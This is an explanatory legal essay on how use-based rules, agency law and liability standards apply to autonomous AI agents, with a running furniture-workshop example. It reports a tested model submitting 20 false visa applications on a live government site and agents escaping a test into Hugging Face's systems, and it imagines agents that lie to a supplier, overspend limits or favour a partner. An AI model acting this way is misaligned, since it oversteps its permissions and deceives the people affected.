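# Use-Based AI Rules When the Actor Is an Autonomous Agent

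## What use-based rules assume about the person acting

A use-based rule is a legal rule that applies to an activity or its effects, whatever model or tool the person used. Laws against fraud, breaking into computers, fixing prices and practising law without a licence are examples. Most of them are older than modern AI but still cover it, because a person can commit fraud with a chatbot as easily as with a letter.

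Rules on models apply to the system itself, before anyone uses it, such as a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. Rules on companies apply to a firm because of its size or line of business. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, combines the two. It would require model cards (published descriptions of a model), independent audits and incident reports, with duties that grow with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A developer that skipped its audit would breach these duties even if nobody was harmed, but someone who used a model to cheat a pensioner would not.

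Legislators wrote most use-based rules for a person who chose the act and whose state of mind a court could examine afterwards. AI agents make these rules harder to apply because the agents act with some independence. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, with little human direction, and uses software tools to take actions such as sending email, moving money, changing a price or running code. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) found only one formal governance framework written for such systems, which Singapore released in January 2026. According to that framework, there is no agreed definition of an agent, but a common feature is "some degree of independent planning and action taking".

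### The elements of a rule

Lawyers divide a rule into elements, and whoever brings the case must prove each one. A typical use-based rule has four: a person, an act, a state of mind, and a setting or result. In fraud, somebody (the person) makes a false statement (the act), knowing it is false and intending the listener to rely on it (the state of mind), and the listener relies on it and loses money (the result). Some rules need fewer elements, such as speed limits, which a driver can break without meaning to.

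An incident that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 shows which elements are missing when the actor is an AI model. As Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Anthropic had told a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy would not load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's public website and submitted that instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

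Under a hypothetical rule against knowingly filing a false application with a government office, the act is clear, since the model filed 20 false applications on a real government website. It is harder to identify the person who acted, because software is not a person in law. A court would have to treat the filings as Anthropic's own. Treating an act or a state of mind as belonging to a particular person is called attribution. Attributing the act to Anthropic would still not prove "knowingly", since no employee decided to file anything. Staff chose to run a test and ran it in a setting from which the model could reach a live website, but neither choice amounts to knowing that a false application was being sent to the State Department.

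When an autonomous agent acts in place of a person, the setting and result that a use-based rule requires are usually still present, and so is the act, in the sense that something happened. The required person and state of mind may be missing, so a rule that needs both is the most likely not to apply.

### One task, four parties

Suppose the owner of a ten-person furniture workshop tells an AI agent to cut monthly costs by a tenth. A large AI lab built the agent, and a bookkeeping-software company offers it to customers and decides what it may access. The agent reads the workshop's invoices, then emails the timber supplier, falsely claiming that a rival has quoted 15 per cent less. The supplier believes the email and drops its price.

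| Party | What it knew | What it chose |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: the AI lab, which built the agent | Perhaps, from testing, that the agent sometimes invents facts when it bargains; nothing about this workshop | To build the agent and sell access to it |
| Deployer: the software company, which put the agent into service and set its permissions | That customers would use it to negotiate with suppliers | To let it send email without anyone's approval |
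| User: the owner, who gave it the task | That it would look for savings | A target of one tenth |
| Third party: the supplier, who neither built, deployed nor instructed it | Only the contents of the email | To lower its price |

The supplier lost money because of a false statement, but nobody in the table lied. The lab may have known of the tendency, the software company knew the setting, and the owner knew the goal, but fraud requires one person who knew that this statement was false.

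Small changes to the facts could supply the missing state of mind. If the owner had typed "tell them whatever works", a court could find that he meant the supplier to be deceived, or at least did not care. If the software company had a folder of complaints about invented quotes and left the email permission switched on, its managers would have known of the risk and taken it. So a court can still find the required state of mind in some cases where an agent acted, but it has to look at earlier decisions about goals, permissions and known faults instead of the moment of the act. Those decisions can be proved only if somebody kept a record of them.

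Real chains can be much longer. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, interviewed in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), describes a person who gives a task to one agent, which then divides the work among thousands of subagents. By the end, no human can easily reconstruct who or what decided each step. Existing precedent does little to settle who in the chain should pay. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, who calls it "unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

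### Texas: a statute built on intent

Legislators still write rules that assume a human mind, even in laws specifically about AI. The main prohibitions in the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* depend on what a person meant to do. The act became law on 22 June 2025, according to AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Unlike the EU AI Act and Colorado's AI law, it does not sort systems by risk, according to Law360's *Unique Aspects Of Texas' Approach To AI Regulation*.

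A person may not develop or deploy an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime, "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class, or with the "sole intent" of impairing someone's constitutional rights. A similar sole-intent ban covers systems for producing child sexual abuse material and unlawful deepfakes. A company that uses an agent to save money has at least one other intent, so on a plain reading the sole-intent bans don't apply to it.

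In a Texas version of the workshop example, the agent also has access to the shift schedule, and it cuts the hours of the three oldest employees because they cost the most. Age is a protected characteristic under the act, somebody deployed the system, and the older workers lost pay. But the act also requires intent to discriminate, and neither the owner nor the software company had any. A disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for one group, is not enough by itself to show that intent. Even if the agent's working notes showed that it had picked people by age, the act requires intent in the *person* who developed or deployed it. On these facts, the act probably would not make the owner liable, though other discrimination law might.

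One of the act's defences rests on the same assumption. A defendant is not liable if "another person" uses its system in a way the act prohibits. That fits a developer whose customer uses an ordinary chatbot for a prohibited purpose, because the blame passes to the customer. When an agent goes wrong without anyone misusing it, there is no other person, so the defence does not apply. The developer will seldom need it, though, because no one will have proved that the developer had the required intent.

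The state attorney general handles almost all enforcement, and victims cannot sue under the act. The attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice before bringing an action, and the company avoids the action if it cures the violation within that period, documents the cure and changes its policies. Otherwise, penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for an uncurable one, with up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation. After a complaint, the attorney general may demand high-level descriptions of a system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs and monitoring. The act does not specifically list records of what the system did on a given day, although a catch-all for other relevant documentation could perhaps cover them.

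One duty in the same act would work well with an autonomous agent. A government agency that offers the public an AI system must disclose to each consumer that they are dealing with AI, even where that is obvious. The duty falls on a named body, which breaks the rule if the notice is missing, whatever its intent.

### Development and use in the Great American AI Act

How much AI regulation must rely on use-based rules depends partly on Congress. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Section 121 would bar states and localities for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The draft would preserve state laws of general application, common-law remedies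 (lawsuits under judge-made law, such as for negligence) and laws on activities "upon or after deployment", according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* lists some of the state rules the draft would preempt. California would lose its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, along with part of a law on watermarking. Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". In their place, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the draft would turn the floor for state legislation into a ceiling.

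The line between development and use would be awkward to draw for agents. A state could still require the bookkeeping company to log what its agent does, because the agent is already in use, but a state law on how the lab trains the underlying model to negotiate would look like regulation of development. The Texas act repeatedly says "develop or deploy", which covers both, so a court might have to decide whether the development half of each prohibition survived. If the states kept only their rules on use, any gap in those rules for acts that no person chose would matter more.

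The draft is not law, but its safety provisions have since advanced separately. On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. Trahan has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) counts the revised version among three major proposals on frontier AI before Congress. None has passed, and none would override stronger state laws. For now, the leading bills no longer include the broad ban on state regulation of development.

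### The White House and existing liability law

The administration drew a similar line in its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, released on 20 March 2026. The framework, as quoted by Common Dreams, recommends that states not regulate AI development, unduly burden the use of AI for activity that "would be lawful if performed without AI", or penalise developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct" involving their models. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) places the last recommendation in a grey area of the law on AI harm. Like the Texas defence, that recommendation assumes that a human wrongdoer stands between the model and the victim.

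By September the emphasis had shifted to the developers. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who was the White House AI czar until March and now chairs the President's science advisory council, told the two companies to stop asking for an approval process that would supersede product liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government would give AI labs no "liability shield". *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) adds that Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible after the company's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bessent told Congress that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). These policy statements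 do not change what a claimant has to prove. They also leave unclear whether an agent acting on no one's instruction comes under the March principle, which protects developers from liability for the wrongs of third parties, or the September one, which makes developers answer for what they build.

The federal approach no longer relies on liability alone. On 9 October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify the consequences of failing to do so. By then, six companies had signed a Joint Commitment on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* treats this commitment as a continuation of self-regulation. On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four goals of the nonbinding accord,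 including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the administration's unpublished framework for new models a de facto licensing system. If he is right, the federal government is regulating models while publicly recommending liability.

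### The case for and against

Supporters of regulating AI by use first point to the expertise of existing regulators. A banking regulator understands lending and a medical board understands treatment, whatever software is involved. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* endorses the administration's advice to work through such bodies and create no new federal rulemaker for AI. Use-based rules also still apply when the models change, because fraud is fraud whichever model is used, and they don't restrict researchers who harm nobody.

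A claim can succeed even if the model is opaque. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes the law professor Anat Lior, who gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that runs a red light. A court may infer fault from the event alone, without examining the underlying data. The example suits negligence and traffic rules, which don't require proof of what the driver was thinking. It helps much less with fraud or the Texas prohibitions.

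Critics doubt that courts are ready to handle AI liability. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* argues that norms of careful conduct are still forming, and that judges without technical training could steer the technology in ways nobody intended. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, wants AI companies to be liable but denies that liability makes regulation unnecessary. That seems logically right, since the law can require a company both to audit a model and to pay for the damage it does, just as it imposes both kinds of duty for drugs and aircraft.

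Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, raises the objection most specific to agents. He told Bloomberg, in remarks that Stanciuc relays, that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The workshop's false quote is a mild case of this problem, in which the supplier can at least find the workshop. Weinstock and his colleagues at Harvard propose sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone answers for them, much as medieval English law sorted animals. In Farrar's account, a city's error-prone advice chatbot is a Pomeranian, a nuisance with a known owner who must put things right. A dangerous system under human control is a pit bull, and its owner can be liable too. Wolves are high-risk agents with no meaningful oversight and no identifiable owner, so a rule that begins "a person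 may not" has nobody to apply to.

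## Agency law: when an AI agent's acts bind the person it acts for

When one person buys, sells or signs for another, agency law determines whether those acts count as the other person's own. It is therefore an obvious place to look for a way to attribute an AI agent's acts to somebody. The vocabulary seems to fit, because a user gives an instruction, the agent carries it out with some discretion, and a third party relies on the outcome. But judges developed the rules for human agents, and some of the rules work only if the agent has beliefs, money or something to lose.

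### Why a program cannot be a legal agent

The standard summary of US agency law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Courts often follow it, though it is not a statute and the law varies somewhat between states. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person (the principal) shows that he wants another person (the agent) to act for him and under his control, and the agent agrees. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning that the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit.

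An AI agent may be under somebody's control, but it is not a person and cannot legally agree to anything. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a comment in the Restatement that a program cannot be a principal or an agent, and that programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Deborah DeMott, the law professor who was the Restatement's Reporter (its lead drafter), compared programs in 2006 to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.

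Kolt points out that "at present" leaves room for a different rule later. He adds that the comment cites only one supporting article, from 2000, and none of the earlier scholarship on the other side. That article described a program as a machine that simply responds to its programming, a description he thinks no longer fits AI agents. Even so, he reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents at common law. Courts can therefore apply the rules on authority to AI agents only by analogy, which works better for some rules than for others.

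### Authority, ratification and employment

A legal agent has actual authority to act when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act done. Actual authority includes implied authority to choose sensible means. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine an assistant whose boss hands over an urgent document at 3 p.m. that must reach a city 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. Given the urgency and the lack of instructions, the choice was probably authorised.

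A court could ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the same instructions, since software has no belief to examine. The answer will not always be clear. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. An instruction to buy eggs would normally imply a reasonable price, but they note that a bird flu outbreak can make it hard to tell what price is reasonable. A court may have better evidence of the instruction than it would with a human assistant, because the user typed it and somebody may have kept a copy.

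Apparent authority fits AI agents much better because it does not depend on the agent's beliefs. A third party must reasonably believe that the actor has authority, and that belief must trace back to something the principal said or did. Suppose the furniture workshop's owner lets an AI agent order timber from the workshop's email account for six months and pays every invoice. The supplier then has good reason to believe the next order is authorized. An unknown bot's claim to be buying for the workshop does not by itself create authority, since the workshop did nothing to support it. Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. An owner who withdraws the agent's permission to buy but doesn't tell the supplier may still have to pay for an order that was already on its way.

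Under the Restatement's rule of estoppel, a person who gave no such signal is still liable to a third party who was harmed by relying on a mistaken belief, if the person carelessly caused that belief or knew of it and didn't take reasonable steps to correct it. This rule also depends on people's conduct, not on the agent's state of mind.

In ratification, a principal agrees after the event to be bound by an act that the agent had no authority to do, and the law then treats the act as authorised from the start (DeMott, *Ratification*). The principal must know the important facts and accept the act, either in words or by conduct such as keeping the goods. Desai and Riedl describe a company whose AI tools misquoted prices and whose chief executive honoured the quotes, which was in effect ratification.

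The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*, however, describes a case about an unlawful advertising text message in which a federal appeals court refused to find ratification because the sender had not acted as the defendants' agent. If ratification requires a legal agent, a person cannot ratify a program's act, because a program is not a legal agent. This should seldom matter in a contract case, because a buyer who knowingly keeps and uses the goods has probably accepted them under ordinary contract law.

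The rule on employers' liability fits AI agents worst. An employer is liable for a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence or fraud) that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer was careful. The Restatement defines an employee as an agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how the work is done. The workshop's owner set a goal and left the method to the software, while the software company set the permissions, so it is unclear which would be the employer. Conduct falls outside the scope of employment if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. For an AI agent, a court would have to replace that intention with something observable, such as the task the agent was working on.

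Most importantly, the employee must have committed a tort. If a human buyer had invented the rival quote to get cheaper timber, the buyer would have committed fraud and the workshop would be liable for it, even if the owner knew nothing. When an AI agent invents the quote, no employee has committed a fraud for which the workshop could be liable. A court could close this gap by treating the software as an employee, but that would be a new rule.

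### Contracts without a legal agent

A contract requires an agreement between two parties, but neither party has to act through a legal agent. In the US, the main source of this rule is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted. Under section 14, two parties' programs can form a contract between them even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. A program can also form a contract for its user by dealing with a person. The act calls the program an "electronic agent", but the drafters regarded it as a tool. According to their official comment, the intention required for a contract comes from the programming and use of the machine.

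Section 14 therefore defeats the objection that no human agreed to the deal, but leaves the terms, and any defence such as mistake, to ordinary contract law. The comment made good sense for a 1999 system that reordered stock whenever the shelf ran low. The workshop owner's intention is harder to find in the programming of an agent that a lab trained and a software company configured, so it has to be found mostly in his decision to use the agent.

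The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It covers any computer system that can act without needing a person to review its actions or intervene, even if its output is unpredictable. The Model Law has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it. Article 5, which resembles section 14, provides that a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed the system's actions.

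Article 7 sets out whose actions they are. If the parties have agreed a procedure for attribution, that procedure governs. Otherwise the action belongs to the person who used the system to carry it out, and a surprising outcome alone does not change this. The person need not have known about the individual steps. UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) lists facts that help identify that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the workshop example these facts point to the owner, although the software company's control over permissions is some evidence that the action was the company's.

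The drafters considered adding a rule on how to determine a party's state of mind when a machine has acted. One suggestion was to examine the system's design and the circumstances in which somebody put it into operation, but they decided to leave the matter to judges. Article 7 can therefore attribute an email to the workshop's owner without establishing that he lied. But under Article 10, his use of an automated system does not by itself relieve him of the consequences of breaking a rule of law.

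India reaches a similar result through older statutes. The Indian Contract Act of 1872 defines an agent as a person employed to act for another, which excludes software. The Information Technology Act of 2000 attributes an electronic record to its originator if it came from an information system "programmed by or on behalf of the originator" to operate automatically. That wording follows UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce. It suits a company that commissions its own ordering software better than the owner of a ready-made agent, which nobody programmed on the owner's behalf. An Indian court could, however, read "programmed" to include typing an instruction. UNCITRAL's guide acknowledges that its earlier texts assumed systems run by or for the parties, whereas the 2024 law allows for systems that third parties operate and the user barely controls.

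### A $500 limit and a $5,000 order

Suppose the workshop's owner tells an AI agent to restock varnish and spend no more than $500, but the agent orders $5,000 worth. Nobody intended an order that large, but the seller wants to be paid for it.

In the first version the seller could see the limit, perhaps because the order carried a delegation record stating it. Under the Restatement, applied by analogy, the agent had no actual authority, because no reasonable reader would take a $500 limit as permission to spend $5,000. It also had no apparent authority, because a seller who could see the limit could not reasonably believe there was none. The owner owes nothing unless he ratifies the order, for instance by using the varnish.

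The Model Law is less generous to him. Article 7 attributes the order to the owner, so he needs Article 8, an optional provision that countries may leave out. Under Article 8 a seller cannot rely on an unexpected action if two conditions hold:

- the buyer could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it.

The visible limit satisfies the second condition. The first depends on whether the owner should have seen the overspend coming. The seller can argue that he should have if the agent had already ignored two earlier limits, or if he typed the limit into a chat window when the software offered a hard cap on the payment card. In a country without Article 8, the owner would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which usually treats a party more favourably if the other side knew about the error.

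In the second version, the limit is in the agent's private settings. The agent still had no actual authority, but the seller can now argue apparent authority. If the workshop regularly places orders of this size through the same account, the seller will probably win. Having the agent buy without revealing whom it acts for would not help the owner, because under the Restatement an undisclosed principal cannot rely on private instructions that a third party would not expect. The owner has a better argument if the account is new and the order would last a ten-person workshop a decade. The same facts would help him under Article 8, because a seller who receives an absurd order should suspect a mistake. If the order is of plausible size, he must pay the $5,000.

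If the agent were human, the owner could then recover the excess from the agent. In an example from Riedl and Desai, an assistant with authority to spend $100 on a courier spends $150 and has to pay the $50 difference. Under that rule, a human buyer would owe the workshop $4,500. An AI agent has no money to pay with, so the owner bears the loss unless he can recover it from the software company. The Model Law preserves any claim he already has against the company but doesn't create one, and the company's terms of service may cap what he can recover.

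Software can prevent the dispute. Desai and Riedl observe that an AI agent can buy only if the seller's systems accept its request, which it usually sends through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). If those systems check the limit, they can reject the $5,000 order before anybody owes anything. Desai and Riedl consider such controls arguably stronger than those on human agents, which rely on the agent's honesty and fear of being sued. That seems right for a spending cap, but such controls don't help with an instruction such as "get a fair price", which no interface can check.

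### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for what its AI told a customer, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), involved a chatbot that could only give information. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that a traveller could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but linked to a page that said the reduction could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and applied for the reduction within a week. The airline refused, though an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

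Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website. The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a legal agent, because agency law exists largely to make principals responsible for their agents' acts.

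The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it had been careless in making the statement, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. Rivers found all five and awarded $812.02 in Canadian dollars, which included $650.88 for the difference in fares, plus interest and fees.

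The decision carries very little weight as precedent. It came from a British Columbia tribunal that handles small claims. It "is not a court decision", as Business Law Today notes, and no court has to follow it. Rivers decided the case on written submissions, and neither side had a lawyer. Moffatt was self-represented, and an employee represented the airline. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a lawyers' mailing list, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases.

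The thin evidence is another reason for caution. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked or supply the contract terms it relied on. Rivers found a lack of reasonable care without hearing how the chatbot was built or tested. A company with good test records might defend itself better, because negligence depends on what the company did to prevent errors.

The timber supplier could try the same claim against the workshop, since it relied on a false statement and lost money. It would not have to prove that anyone lied, but it would have difficulty showing that the workshop owed it a duty of care. In Moffatt, that duty came from the relationship between a service provider and a consumer, and two businesses negotiating a price may owe each other less.

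### How far the analogy holds

Scholars who find agency law useful for AI agents do not want courts simply to apply it. Kolt uses it to analyze problems that AI agents share with human ones, such as knowing things the principal doesn't and having to interpret vague instructions. He imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform, without saying which platform to use, what to sell or how to market it. The Restatement requires a human agent to infer what the principal reasonably wants and, in some circumstances, to ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals, so that they ask too. He is more doubtful about the usual ways of controlling agents, because rewards and penalties might not change what software does and people may be unable to monitor it as fast as it acts.

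Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent by technical means. The most useful item concerns loyalty. In an example from their 2025 paper, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user sees a purchase within budget and has no reason to complain, but a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

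Critics reply that an AI agent cannot owe that duty in a form a court could enforce. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, gives the fullest version of the argument. According to the paper, an AI agent has several masters by design. The lab trains it, a host adds system instructions, a developer adds more, and the user's request comes last. The earlier instructions often override the user's, sometimes for good reason, since an agent with undivided loyalty to its user would help with crimes. An agent that betrays its user also has no assets to seize, licence to lose or freedom to restrict.

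It may not be clear who the principal is. If a traveller tells an airline's AI agent to book a seat for less than $300, the paper treats the traveller as the third party, because the agent works for the airline. A traveller who books the seat through a personal assistant looks much more like a principal.

Both sides accept that software cannot be a legal agent today, so they mainly disagree about what to borrow from agency law. Kolt suggests that agency might be a matter of degree, with a stronger case for applying it as the AI agent becomes more autonomous. He also quotes the law professor Simon Chesterman, who argues almost the reverse. Chesterman says agency law stops being useful when AI becomes most autonomous, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. Apparent authority resolves much of this objection for contracts, because a seller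 who reasonably trusted the appearance of authority gets paid even if the agent ignored its instructions. Chesterman's point is stronger for accidents and intrusions, where the victim never relied on any appearance of authority and often did not know that an agent was there.

The rules that protect third parties therefore carry over to AI agents fairly well, since they depend on what the user showed and what the seller could reasonably believe, but the rules that discipline the agent apply only if a person or company serves as the legal agent in the AI's place. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that the only plausible candidate is the company providing the service, which would take full responsibility for what its software does. A company can be a legal agent, and job applicants argued that a software vendor was one in the American case Mobley v. Workday. The user who paid $450 would then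 have a solvent defendant to sue and a duty of loyalty to enforce.

Providers have strong reasons to resist that role, and according to the paper, their terms of service often limit liability and require arbitration. Agency law restricts one kind of waiver, a principal's consent to disloyal conduct. Under the Restatement, that consent counts only if the agent acted in good faith and disclosed the important facts, and if it covers a specific act or a specified type of act that could reasonably be expected. A general clause permitting the provider to favour its commercial partners might fail that test. But the user would first have to persuade a court that the provider had agreed to act on the user's behalf and under the user's control, and a provider can draft its terms to deny both.

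## Rules that hold a company responsible without proof of intent

Some use-based rules let a third party or a regulator win a case without proving anyone's intent. Under strict liability, a company is liable for a harmful result however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a court compares what the company did with what a reasonable company would have done. Neither rule depends on what anyone intended at the time, so both work in much the same way whether a clerk or an AI agent carried out the act.

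### Ayres and Balkin's objective standards

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) makes the general case for rules that don't require proof of intent. If liability depends on intention and software has none, people could escape liability by handing a task to software. Ayres and Balkin, both Yale law professors, would prevent this with two techniques that courts already use for people and corporations.

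The law can hold an actor responsible without proof of actual intent in two ways. The first is to ascribe an intention. If a person acts knowing that an injury is substantially certain to follow, tort law treats him as having intended it. Ayres and Balkin would similarly presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The second is to measure conduct against an outside standard, whatever the actor was thinking. Where a human would be liable only for purpose, knowledge or recklessness, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. Where the law already holds humans to a stricter standard, such as a fiduciary's duty to a client, a company that uses software for the job would have to meet it too, so that nobody gets a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

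In the workshop example, a court would presume that the AI agent meant the timber supplier to believe the invented quote, since that was the foreseeable effect of sending it. The supplier could then win without proving that any person lied, because the court would examine whether the lab had tested for invented facts, whether the software company should have required approval for emails, and whether the owner should have checked them.

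Ayres and Balkin work through defamation in most detail. Someone might ask a language model to list a named person's crimes and get a list of invented ones. In the US, a public figure who sues must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to look for malice in a model. They prefer to compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it does not investigate before it writes. Its designers would have to choose training data carefully, test the model, filter its output and fix new problems, and a warning label would not excuse a poor design. The person who typed the prompt does have intentions, so ordinary defamation law would mostly still apply to him. If he set out to get damaging material about a public figure, true or not,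 and then published it, Ayres and Balkin would treat that as actual malice.

A company can infringe copyright without intending to, but a court can award up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. Ayres and Balkin suggest letting an AI company claim fair use, the US exception for certain unlicensed copying, only if it has taken reasonable precautions, such as filters that block copied passages. They point to a similar condition in a bill that Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced in December 2023. The bill would have removed the need to prove intent for some securities violations involving AI, but spared anyone who had taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

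The most serious objection is that the law sometimes has good reason to require proof of a guilty mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for threats must show that he had some understanding that his words were threatening. Otherwise, people unsure whether their words count as threats might keep quiet. Ayres and Balkin reply that today's programs have no liberty to protect and that nobody can frighten them into silence.

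That reply is only partly convincing, because the company paying the damages can be frightened. It might make its model refuse to discuss anyone with a criminal record, which would suppress true statements along with false ones. A better answer is that negligence requires only reasonable precautions, so a company that tested and filtered sensibly would not be liable for the errors that remained. However, a person defamed by one of those errors would recover nothing from the company.

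### Unfair and deceptive practices

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the purchase. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. Neither test requires intent. If the workshop's AI agent tells shoppers that a veneered table is solid oak, the workshop has probably deceived them, even if the owner never saw the message. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce section 5, so a cheated shopper would have to sue under another law.

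The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, applied this approach to AI agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, by Zweifel-Keegan, reports Ferguson as saying that describing agents in human terms is an attempt to shield companies from liability. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," Ferguson said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan, who works for a privacy professionals' association, thinks this remark creates a de facto federal standard for keeping logs. That seems too strong a reading of a remark at a public event, though a company without logs would find it harder to answer an FTC investigation.

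Ferguson's comparison fits an agent that did what its user asked, but it is less helpful when the agent did something nobody asked for, as in the workshop example. His earlier position on Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing tool, gives some idea of when he might hold a company responsible. In 2024 the FTC imposed a consent order (a settlement with binding terms) on Rytr because customers could use the tool to generate fake reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that unfairness requires proof of a substantial injury and that the FTC should not penalise a developer merely because others could misuse a general-purpose tool.

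The FTC set the order aside in 2025, after Ferguson became chairman. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency noted that the complaint did not allege that Rytr had written deceptive material itself, that the product was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr "knew or had reason to know" that customers would use it to break the law. Ferguson's two positions are compatible because a business that puts an agent to work is responsible for what the agent tells consumers, while the developer of a general tool usually isn't responsible for its customers' deceptions. But "reason to know" is an objective standard, and a lab whose own tests showed that its agent invents facts would have trouble arguing that it had no reason to know.

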